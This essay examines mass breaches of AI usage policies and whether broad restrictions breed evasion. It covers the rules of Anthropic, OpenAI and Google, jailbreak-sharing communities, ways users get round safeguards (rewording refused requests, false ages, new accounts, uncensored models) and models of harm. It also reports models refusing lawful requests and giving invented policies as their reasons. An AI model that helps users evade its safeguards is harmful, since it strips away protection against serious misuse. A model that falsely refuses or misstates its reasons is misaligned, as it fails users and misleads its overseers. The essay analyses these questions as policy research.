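# Mass noncompliance with AI usage policies and what it means for safety rules

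## What AI usage policies forbid and how people get round them

An AI usage policy is a set of rules on what people may do with an AI system. The companies behind the best-known chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), each publish one. Employers, schools, scientific publishers and online forums set further rules for their own members. Many people break these rules, some unknowingly and some on purpose. People who think about AI safety disagree about what the deliberate breaches mean. Some think broad restrictions encourage evasion, others that restrictions still prevent a good deal of harm even when some people get round them, and others that rules on users matter less than rules on which models a company may release. The significance of a breach depends largely on which rule the person broke and whether anyone was in a position to notice.

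### The kinds of rule

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three companies' policies. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. Much of it concerns serious harm to other people. The policy bars people from using Claude to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, disrupt power grids or water treatment, write malware, or produce sexual material involving children. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, and Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) overlap with it heavily. All three forbid help for terrorism, attacks on computer systems and intimate images of people who have not consented.

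The companies differ on lawful but sensitive content. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats". Google forbids pornography but may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. OpenAI's policy has no general ban, and its rules on sexual content deal with violence, lack of consent and minors. An explicit love scene in a novel therefore breaks Anthropic's rules, might qualify for an exception under Google's, and isn't covered by OpenAI's. Some policies also restrict lawful uses unrelated to sex. For example, OpenAI bars the use of its services for political campaigning and real-money gambling, and Anthropic bars content that glorifies gore.

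Some rules allow a use on certain conditions instead of banning it. A business may use Claude to screen job applicants or recommend a medical treatment, but a qualified person must review the result, and the applicant or patient must be told that AI was used.

Other rules limit who may use the service. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a restricted version of its chatbot for teenagers. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Anthropic offers Claude only in certain countries, which do not include China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended that rule to any business more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever the business operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). One of its reasons was that such firms could use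 Claude to advance their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

That reason is partly about safety and partly about competition, as are the reasons for several other rules. OpenAI forbids customers to train rival models on its outputs, arguing that the new model can gain the capabilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists a requirement that services get approval before passing other people's requests to its models. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale of access. A total of "violations" that includes both resellers and would-be poisoners is hard to interpret as a measure of danger or of public attitudes to safety rules.

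The rules also change. OpenAI's published record of revisions goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not use its models to build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. The current policy has no such rule.

Groups other than the provider also set rules on AI use. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum on open-source software, banned AI projects; Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, described the harm to developers who work alone. Providers' policies partly reinforce such local rules. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". A student who hands in a chatbot's essay against the school's rules therefore breaks both the school's policy and the provider's, though only the school is likely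 to find out.

### One request, from training to ban

Suppose a novelist asks Gemini for an explicit love scene between two adults. Gemini is a hosted model, which means it runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can filter requests and ban accounts.

The first safeguard was the model's training, which took place before the novelist typed anything. Developers train models on people's judgments of better and worse answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and the trained models refuse some requests. At the training stage, the provider knows nothing about this particular user. The model has only the conversation to go on, so it cannot check that the person is a novelist or an adult.

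What models are trained to refuse only loosely matches the usage policy. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy then ruled out, without trying to get round the safeguards. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, answered 41% of them on average, and GPT-4 answered 44%. The models answered questions on political lobbying, legal opinion and pornography more readily than questions on crime. Those models are several generations old, but the experiment shows that a user can breach a policy without meeting any resistance. Models can also refuse requests that the policy allows, which is called false refusal. If Google would accept the novelist's scene as art, Gemini's refusal to write it would be a false refusal.

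The next safeguard is the filter, a separate program that checks the user's text on its way in, or the model's text on its way out, and blocks what falls into forbidden categories. The add-on filters of 2023 were weak. The best of three that Shen and colleagues tested lowered the success rate of attempts to defeat the safeguards by only nine percentage points. Providers also scan for misuse without necessarily blocking anything. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for sexually explicit content, among other things, in the traffic that reaches Gemini through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. A scanner can examine every word of the novelist's request and still miss its purpose, which may be the only thing that separates a permitted use from a forbidden one. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a block is not in itself proof of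 a violation. It also lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser filters.

If the novelist keeps asking, the provider can act against the account. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users when it confirms a violation, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on their use of its AI products or on their whole Google account. Users can appeal. Anthropic may warn users, slow down their access, suspend them or ban them. Banned users can still log in to delete their account or, within limits, export their data, according to Anthropic's support page on appeals. For businesses that use its API, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating traffic across the customer's entire account, which may serve many people. Anthropic's *System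 Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026.

At this stage the provider can compare a user's conversations over weeks and draw on what the user gave at sign-up. It still does not see who is typing or what happens to the text afterwards. Google's records of the conversation would look the same whether the love scene ended up in a novel or in a message to a stranger who did not ask for it.

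The novelist could instead use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. If the model runs on a home computer, the developer doesn't see the request, no company filter checks it, and there is no account to warn or ban. The only safeguard left is the model's training, which the user can also change. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses.

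Usage policies can cover models that people download. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), for instance, applies to a set of medical models and to altered versions of them. But when someone runs one of these models on their own machine, Google learns of a breach only if someone reports it or the output appears in public. A model is ungoverned when it runs where nobody enforces a usage policy. An open-weight model is not necessarily ungoverned, because a company that hosts one on its own servers can filter requests and ban accounts like any other provider.

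### Noncompliance and evasion

Noncompliance is any breach of a usage policy, even by someone who doesn't know the rule, so it is easy to commit. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), people accept the usage policy by using Claude, so someone who asks for an erotic story breaks the policy even if they don't know that Anthropic forbids such requests.

Evasion is knowing noncompliance, and it includes failed attempts. Server logs do not record whether users knew they were breaking a policy, so a provider's count of violations will mix innocent breaches with deliberate ones. Asking people in a survey whether they have tried to get round a refusal measures evasion more closely, provided they answer honestly.

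Some cases fit neither term well. For example, a user who meets a false refusal may coax the model into answering anyway. The content was within the rules, but OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and states no exception for safeguards that misfire. It also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which on its face covers a researcher who probes a model to report its faults. People who evade a rule may still see it as legitimate, meaning they believe that the rule-maker is entitled to set it and that they ought to follow it.

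The jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse, is the form of evasion with the longest public record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid jailbreaking. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a UK survey by Grosse and Ebert, found that people about equally often cited entertainment, curiosity about the model's limits and a wish for information it had withheld as motives.

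Lying about age or location gets users past access checks without manipulating the model itself. Providers have responded by relying less on what users declare. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) that OpenAI estimates a user's age from conversation topics, the hours and frequency of use, and the age of the account. The system can treat someone as a teenager whatever birth date they entered. Adults it misjudges can submit a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, so some honest users give up a little privacy because of the check. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban.

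A person whose account is banned may open another. Anthropic forbids this, along with switching to a second account that already exists, giving access to someone it has banned, and spreading activity over several accounts to avoid detection. To enforce any of these rules, the company must first work out that two accounts are connected.

Turning to an uncensored model differs from other workarounds because the user leaves the provider's service. A person who gives up on Claude and runs an uncensored model at home no longer breaches Anthropic's policy, though the downloaded model's own terms may still apply. Displacement is when a restriction on one model or service causes someone to move to another. Anthropic's records would show at most that the person stopped using Claude, not why.

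Customers also can't rely on the word "uncensored" in an advertisement to know what they are buying. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reported in August 2026 on research into a chatbot marketed to criminals as free of filters. The researchers found that its sellers were reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a hosted model. Customers may not have realised that their requests were still going to a big provider.

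People can break an employer's, school's or publisher's rules on AI use without having to trick the AI system. When an employee pastes a confidential report into a chatbot for a summary, or a reviewer asks for comments on a manuscript, the request looks ordinary and the model answers it. The employee or reviewer may hide this use from their boss or editor.

### Jailbreak-sharing communities, 2022 to 2026

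People began sharing jailbreaks online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, mainly on Reddit forums and in Discord chat groups, which people join by invitation. Shen and colleagues tracked these exchanges from December 2022 to December 2023. They collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord groups, three websites and two public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks.

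Shen and colleagues' best-known figure is 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts that an algorithm grouped by similar wording, not groups of people. About nine in ten of the clusters contain fewer than nine prompts. The data include 803 user accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, and the busiest, on Discord, refined and posted 36 over 250 days. Shen and colleagues concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing.

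Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks in the collection came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites where people publish prompts of every kind. JailbreakChat, a site dedicated to jailbreaks, had stopped updating after May. Some Discord users asked one another not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection.

Reddit's main jailbreaking forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, gained 12,800 members in six months in 2023. It had more than 229,000 by 18 December 2025, when PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned it without warning. Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the site's normal operation. Some of the activity there was more than play. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a thread on the forum in which one user asked for a photo of a woman in a sari to be altered to show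 her in a bikini, and another supplied the fake. Reddit removed both posts after the magazine asked about them.

The social network X also banned jailbreaking in its terms from 15 January 2026, and PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub, which hosts software projects, was taking down collections of jailbreaking material. Members of the banned subreddit were already regrouping on Discord servers and on decentralised platforms, where no single company can close a forum. PiunikaWeb did not report how many moved.

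The oldest and most widely shared family of jailbreak prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI and others had patched their models against it. Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026 for *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*. ChatGPT often refused the well-known jailbreak phrases from the early years, but it still gave substantive answers to most of the jailbreaks in their final set.

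## The case that broad restrictions breed evasion

One explanation for the persistence of jailbreaking is that AI companies forbid too much. On this view, rules against erotica, gore or political material prevent little harm, and they teach ordinary users to work around safeguards that also guard against weapons and malware. The argument has five premises:

1. People follow rules mainly because they think the rules are right and that the rule-maker acts fairly. Fear of punishment matters less.
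2. AI companies' rules, and the refusals that enforce them, block a good deal that users consider harmless.
3. Users who run into such refusals learn to get round them.
4. The habit of evasion, and contempt for the rules, spread to the rules that prevent serious harm.
5. Some users leave for ungoverned models, where nobody enforces any rules.

All five premises are empirical, so evidence could disprove any of them. The conclusion that companies should restrict less also depends on a value judgement. Someone could accept all five and still think that a ban on, say, glorifying gore is worth some lost compliance elsewhere.

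### Why people follow rules

The idea that compliance depends on respect comes from research on law. In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler compared an instrumental explanation for compliance, in which people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the risk of punishment, with a normative one, in which they comply because they think they should. He found that people obey the law primarily because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, and advised lawmakers to make legal systems worthy of respect instead of trying to instil fear.

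In Tyler's account, legitimacy comes largely from fair procedure. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) lists four things people look for in an authority: a chance to give their side (voice), consistent and impartial decisions with reasons (neutrality), courtesy (respect), and signs that the authority sincerely cares about their needs (trust). People who find these things accept a decision against them more readily. By contrast, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) warn in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that regulating behaviour through threats can undermine people's own commitment to the rules.

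In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued that criminal law controls crime partly through its moral credibility, which is its reputation for assigning blame and punishment as the community thinks just. When what the law forbids or how severely it punishes departs from those shared judgements, the law loses credibility and some of its power to prevent crime.

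Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, describe several ways the law can lose influence when people see it often condemn the wrong things. Witnesses stop coming forward, jurors disregard their instructions, and offenders resist the process. A conviction no longer carries much stigma. People also stop deferring to the law in unclear cases. When conduct looks harmless but has serious consequences, people who trust the law may obey a ban on it without fully understanding the reason. People who have lost that trust can dismiss the ban as "wrong again".

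Unclear cases are common in AI use. A biology student may not see why a model answers one question about a virus and refuses the next. The student has some reason to think the refusal makes sense if the model's earlier refusals did, but less reason if the model has also refused to write a murder scene in a short story.

Tyler holds that people judge procedures separately from outcomes, so an AI company could keep broad rules and still win compliance by explaining its refusals and hearing appeals. On Robinson and Darley's theory, though, broad rules are themselves a problem if users see nothing wrong with what the company forbids. Evidence that fair treatment improves compliance therefore supports better explanations and appeals, but not necessarily fewer rules. Bowers and Robinson think legal systems should pursue both fair procedure and just results, but should usually put moral credibility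 first when they can effectively pursue only one.

Scholars also dispute how much compliance a legal system gains by following popular ideas of justice. Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, reported studies suggesting that unjust punishment undermines crime control. *How to improve empirical desert* objects that supporters of empirical desert have cherry-picked the moral intuitions that suit the theory and have not shown how much weight the extra compliance deserves against other consequences. Robinson (2014), in *Empirical desert, individual prevention, and limiting retributivism*, again defended the theory, in reply to seven sets of studies by Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein.

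Unlike police forces, AI providers can check every request. A filter that works stops people whether or not they respect the rule. Respect matters more where filters fail or where the danger lies in the user's purpose, which a filter cannot detect. The premise would be wrong for AI if users' behaviour depended mostly on the chance of a ban and the difficulty of evasion, and hardly at all on their opinion of the rules.

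### How much AI rules block that users consider harmless

Free-expression groups have documented many refusals of lawful requests. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed the policies of six chatbots. They agreed that society must act firmly against grave harms, including child exploitation material and existential risks, but objected to the assumption that AI should never produce anything that counts as "disinformation" or "hate speech".

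Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank, later set out the broader argument in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an essay for FIRE, a US free-speech organisation. He criticises what he calls "Preemptive Safetyism", which treats some speech as inherently harmful and tries to block it before anyone has created it. The alternative, "User Empowerment", treats AI as a neutral tool and attributes harm to how people use it. Mchangama wants the law to forbid fraud and harassment committed with AI but leave chatbots free to discuss controversial politics.

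The think tank's tests suggest that the problem has shrunk. In 2024 the six chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts on lawful but controversial topics, such as transgender athletes in women's sports and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. When the researchers repeated the test in 2025, the figure was about 25%. Later that year Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) put 64 prompts to each of eight newer models. All except Alibaba's Qwen answered at least 73% of them, and those from xAI, Google and Meta answered more than 90%. Usage policies had improved less. The researchers found that the policies were broad and vague, and that companies seldom justified their restrictions on hate speech and disinformation as necessary or proportionate. The researchers nevertheless called safeguards "both natural and necessary".

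If refusals of harmless requests drive evasion, evasion should have become less common as those refusals declined, unless something else was increasing it. The free-expression groups object to broad restrictions because the restrictions limit what people can say and find out, and that objection would stand even if every user complied.

Refusals can also fail Tyler's tests of fair procedure. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a report for which it asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It found that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The testers sent their requests from Australia, and most of the models ran on servers in the United States, so the restrictive countries'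 laws did not apply.

Some models explained a refusal by citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. The Board cautioned that a model's explanation of its own refusal does not reliably identify the cause. Users are therefore treated inconsistently without being told the real reason, and they cannot judge whether a rule is reasonable if they don't know what it is. Narrowing the usage policy would not fix this, because the fault lies in how the models behave.

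The Future of Free Speech's own polling is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. In every one of the 33 countries it surveyed, fewer than half the public supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for deepfakes of politicians was no higher than 38% in any country. Robinson and Darley's theory concerns the community's shared judgement, and on these subjects the community seems to favour restrictions. A refusal could annoy the person who made the request and still match what most people think is right.

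A defender of the view could answer that these questions were about AI content in general. People may favour a limit on what others can generate and still resent it when a chatbot refuses them. Heavy users, who presumably are refused most often, may also be more permissive than the public. A better test would show users a sample of refused requests, including their own, and ask which refusals were justified. If users thought nearly all the refusals were justified, the premise that AI rules block much that users consider harmless would be wrong.

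People probably agree more widely on rules against the most serious wrongs. Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, found that people's intuitions about physical aggression, theft and deception in transactions are specific and widely shared across cultures. AI rules against helping with violence or fraud can draw on that agreement more than rules on offensive speech or sexual content can, so supporters of this view would keep the rules on violence and fraud and cut back the others.

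### From one refusal to a habit

Suppose Gemini refuses to write a novelist's love scene, and the novelist rewords the request until it complies. The novelist has learned that rewording can get past a refusal, and has probably suffered no penalty for it. It is then natural to try the same thing after the next refusal, whatever the subject.

Research on policing suggests that a few bad experiences may have a large effect. Bowers and Robinson report that unfair treatment by the police lowers people's opinion of legal authorities more than fair treatment raises it. They also cite a finding that defendants' treatment by the police affected their view of the courts. If AI users react the same way, a few silly refusals could outweigh hundreds of useful answers, and resentment of one rule could affect how people see the others.

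Contempt for one rule is less likely to spread to rules that people have other reasons to follow. Making a chemical weapon is a serious crime that hardly anyone wants to commit, and a novelist who thinks Google's rules on sex are absurd is no more likely to want to commit it. Loss of respect would matter more in borderline cases, such as when a hobbyist wants to test a stranger's website for security holes and sees no harm in it.

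Evasion techniques can spread even if nobody's morals change. Many people with harmless aims work out how to get past refusals and share what they find, and a few people with harmful aims use it. Shen and colleagues found that amateurs did most of the early sharing of jailbreaks, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that the amateurs were reacting to refusals they thought unreasonable. Some respondents to Grosse and Ebert's UK survey wanted entertainment or were curious about a model's limits, and narrower rules would do little about either motive.

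This part of the argument would be weaker if users mostly gave up after a refusal, or if they evaded refusals they considered fair as readily as ones they resented. It would also be weaker if people who had met many false refusals were no more likely than similar users to try to evade the rules on malware or weapons. The techniques people use to get erotica might also fail on better-defended subjects. If they did, practising them would be of little use there. A company that relaxed one rule could test for the effect directly by checking whether attempts to evade its remaining rules became less common.

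### Leaving for models without rules

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops software that strips the refusals out of open-weight models. In May 2026 Weidmann told the US broadcaster NPR why (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WYSU, 2026). Weidmann objected to "this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", meaning the big AI companies, and said that their control produces "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann sees AI models as tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and criminal use as a consequence of their being tools. Weidmann also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever".

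The first complaint is about legitimacy in Tyler's sense, since it denies that the companies are entitled to decide. A shorter list of forbidden uses would not answer it, because the same few companies would still write the list. It also would not address the worry about power, which applies to any restriction that binds the public but not the companies or governments that control the best models. Weidmann's position is therefore more radical than the free-expression groups', who accept that companies should have some rules. Narrower policies might keep a frustrated novelist on a hosted model, but they would probably not win over people who share Weidmann's objections.

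The safety concern is that a person who leaves a provider over a minor rule escapes the major ones too. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to write erotica has a model that will also answer questions about explosives, and no provider will notice if they ask. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that the more worrying risk is encouragement. Some altered models respond enthusiastically to a bomb plot, which Hunter fears could push an isolated person further towards violence.

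Most people who switch to uncensored models will never ask about bombs, and some have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. WYSU gives the examples of cybersecurity research and police simulating possible terrorist attacks. Weidmann's reasons are those of someone who builds the software, and its users may have others. The claim that broad rules drive people away would be wrong if most users of uncensored models came for privacy, low cost or offline use, or had never met a refusal that bothered them. The growing number of such models can't settle this, because it doesn't show why people download them.

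### Whether theories of law apply to terms of service

Tyler, Robinson and Darley developed their theories to explain obedience to the state, but a usage policy is part of a private contract. People may feel a duty to obey their country's laws without feeling any duty to Google. Katsaros and colleagues, including Tyler, acknowledge that legal authorities have an inherent legitimacy that private companies may not be able to reproduce.

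They also give a psychological reason for doubt. Fair treatment matters to people partly because it signals that they belong to a group and have standing in it. Treatment by strangers carries no such signal, and people dealing with outsiders care more about the outcome. Users of a social network may feel that they belong to a community, but someone who asks a chatbot for help in private has no obvious one.

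Even so, Tyler's theory has had some success outside the law. Researchers have applied it to managers, teachers and families, and Katsaros and colleagues found that Twitter rule-breakers who felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to break the rules again. If the theory does prove weak for chatbots, that is little comfort to companies with broad policies. Courteous explanations will do little to placate users who care mainly about outcomes, so the number of things a company refuses to do will matter more.

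Robinson and Darley's argument is harder to apply to usage policies, which may not express a community's moral condemnation as a criminal conviction does. A company can forbid erotica for the same reason that a family restaurant doesn't serve spirits. Customers who see the rule as a business decision have no reason to doubt the company's judgement about bioweapons. The risk to credibility is greater when a model presents a refusal as a matter of safety. Claude Opus 4 declined one of the Oversight Board's requests for protest material partly on the grounds that it could "escalate tension". A user who finds that reason far-fetched may well be more sceptical the next time a model cites safety.

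Chatbot users can also leave far more easily than citizens can leave a legal system. Many who stay have never read the company's terms, and some stay only because the product is good, which weakens the argument that staying means accepting the terms. People who dislike a rule can also leave instead of obeying or evading it. This harms safety much less if they switch to another hosted model than if they switch to an uncensored one.

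## The case that imperfect restrictions still reduce harm

People who defend AI restrictions can accept that many users evade them and still think the rules are worth keeping. They compare the harm people do under a rule with the harm the same people would do without it. If 1,000 people want a chatbot's help with fraud and a rule stops 400 of them, most still evade the rule, but 400 fewer people get the help. A high rate of evasion therefore doesn't by itself show that a rule has failed.

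### What a leaky rule can do

Getting past a refusal takes effort, and people differ in how much they will make. Someone who asks for a fake nude of a colleague out of anger or boredom may drop the idea at the first refusal, but someone who has planned a fraud for weeks will probably try again.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned this idea into a model that an AI company could use to estimate risk. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 who would need at least two weeks' work to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how the novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, and how much time such people are willing to spend. The company then pays testers to defeat its safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. In symbols, the yearly risk is

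aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours of work, and f(t) describes how attempts are spread over the hours people are willing to put in. Safeguards work by lowering p(t), because some of the novice's hours now go on getting past refusals. To find out how much risk the AI model adds, the company subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the model.

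Suppose a harmful project takes 200 hours with an unrestricted model and safeguards add another 100. People willing to spend 300 hours still succeed, and people who would have quit before 200 were going to fail anyway. The safeguards stop only people who would spend at least 200 hours but less than 300, so a modest delay prevents a lot of harm if many people fall in that range and almost none if hardly any do.

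Failed attempts also leave traces that can lead to a ban. Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as a further delay, since the user has to get a new account, and identity checks make that slower. Their hypothetical company also pays people to report jailbreaks and updates its model and filters every 24 hours to resist known ones, so a technique that works may stop working within a day. Anthropic has issued millions of bans, but that figure doesn't show how many of the banned users simply opened another account.

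A rule also sets a default. People who never think about getting round a refusal use the restricted model as it is. Those who do get round it must do so deliberately, which makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they saw nothing wrong. A published ban on nonconsensual sexual images also gives schools and employers a standard to cite. This benefit probably depends on legitimacy more than the others do, because a norm does little to guide people who despise it.

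A restriction that eventually fails can still reduce harm by delaying misuse, though the delay does little good unless people use it to fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. If a rule keeps most criminals from using a new capability for six months, and software companies repair the relevant flaws in five, later evasion of the rule does much less damage.

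### A model of evasion, switching and harm

A simple model shows when these benefits outweigh the harm from people who leave. Suppose that everyone who wants a certain forbidden output would do the same amount of harm with it if the hosted model had no rule against it. Under the rule, a share e of them evade it and do that harm anyway. A share d switch to an ungoverned model, where each does k times as much harm. The rest give up. Harm under the rule, as a fraction of harm without it, is then

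e + dk

and the rule reduces harm if this is below 1. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any measurement of real users.

| Evade (e) | Switch (d) | Harm per switcher (k) | e + dk | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.45 | falls by 55% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.10 | rises by 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | falls by 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.70 | falls by 30% |

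Evasion is almost the same in the top two rows, at 25% and 30%, but the rule increases harm in the second because four times as many people switch. In the bottom row, most people evade the rule, yet it still prevents nearly a third of the harm. Evasion alone cannot make a rule harmful in this model, because evaders do at most the harm that would have happened anyway. The rule can increase harm only if k is above 1.

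The value of k may be above 1 because nothing in an ungoverned model blocks the user's next, more serious request, and some altered models encourage violent plans. It could also be below 1 if the ungoverned model is less capable or too hard to run. If e is 0.25 and k is 2, the rule does more good than harm as long as fewer than 37.5% of people switch to an ungoverned model.

The formula covers one rule at a time, which can make a broad usage policy look better than it is. People who leave over one rule also escape all the others, so a ban on erotica might seem harmless when assessed alone and still increase harm overall. To detect this, a company would have to count every kind of harm that people do after switching, including harm unrelated to their reason for leaving.

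Legitimate users bear a cost too. If H is the harm people would do without the rule and L is what false refusals and other burdens cost legitimate users, measured in the same units, the rule is worth having when

H(1 − e − dk) > L

Love scenes cause almost no harm, so a ban on them is unjustified if it burdens users even slightly. Weapons that could kill very many people may be so harmful that a restriction is justified even if it reduces the harm only slightly and irritates users a great deal.

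Suppose a rule against helping with biological weapons lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 10,000. On average that saves ten lives a year, or 400 years of life if each victim would have lived another 40 years. Suppose the rule also causes ten million false refusals a year that each waste a minute, or about 19 years in total. The rule would still do more good than harm if each false refusal wasted 20 minutes, even counting a minute of annoyance as equal to a minute of lost life.

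The weak point in this calculation is the figure of one in 10,000, which is very hard to estimate. Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm can justify almost any restriction, so a company needs some independent reason to think that the material it blocks would help an attacker. The calculation should also count the harm from false refusals, which can be worse than lost time. If a model refuses to help a scientist with vaccine research, people may die as a result.

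### Drinking under Prohibition

Prohibition appears to have cut Americans' drinking by roughly a third, even though they broke the law on a huge scale. The United States banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. There were no reliable records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate consumption. They estimated that it fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to about 60–70%.

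Health also seems to have improved, at least early in Prohibition. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, a history of the US agency for alcohol research, quotes a commission that found fewer deaths from liver cirrhosis, fewer hospital admissions for alcoholism and far fewer arrests for public drunkenness. The commission also said that many Americans saw Prohibition as an "intolerable abridgement of personal freedom".

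It is harder to say how much of the fall in drinking the law caused. An essay in Boston University's *POV* series points out that the country was in a severe recession in 1920 and 1921, and that drinking rebounded as people became able to afford illegal liquor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that regards Prohibition as a failure, notes that consumption per person had been falling steadily before the ban. Miron himself later became more sceptical, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He considered whether the ban had made alcohol more attractive as a "forbidden fruit", and whether bootleggers could evade the law so cheaply that prices hardly rose. The data gave some support to the second explanation. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron,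 2003) found that state bans had had little effect on cirrhosis deaths.

Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank almost the same amount immediately after Prohibition as in its last years. If the law had been holding consumption down by a third, drinking would probably have jumped at repeal. Perhaps the Great Depression left people with little to spend on drink, or perhaps more than a decade of Prohibition had changed their habits, which would support the idea that a rule can shape a norm. Or perhaps the law was no longer reducing drinking much by then. A third probably overstates its effect in its later years.

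Prohibition had serious side effects. The Cato Institute lists more dangerous liquor, organised crime, corruption, overburdened courts and drinkers who turned to other drugs. In terms of the model, nearly everyone who kept drinking had switched to an unregulated supply. When consumption was 30% of its old level, each illegal drink would have had to do more than three times the harm of a legal one to cancel the benefit of reduced drinking. At 65%, about one and a half times the harm would have been enough, which is plausible counting gang violence and bribery as well as poisonings. The ban could therefore have been worthwhile in 1921 and harmful by 1929, even though Americans drank less in both years than before 1920.

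Narrower bans on alcohol have a better record than Prohibition. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition*, a paper summarised by the temperance organisation Movendi, argues that Prohibition does not show that such bans always fail, and that later, partial prohibitions brought substantial health benefits at an acceptable social cost, even without much enforcement. This suggests that a limited rule on AI use can change behaviour even if few offenders are caught. It also supports confining rules to the worst uses, as critics of broad usage policies want.

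Prohibition is an imperfect comparison for AI restrictions. A provider can scan every request on its own servers, but Prohibition agents could not inspect every bottle. Bootleggers also had to make or smuggle each new case of whiskey, while anyone can copy a jailbreak or an uncensored model almost for free. AI restrictions may therefore work better than Prohibition where a provider controls access, and worse once people have their own copy of a model that no provider controls.

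### How AI companies rely on this reasoning

Providers don't promise that their safeguards will stop everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can never reduce AI's risks to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. In his view, whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

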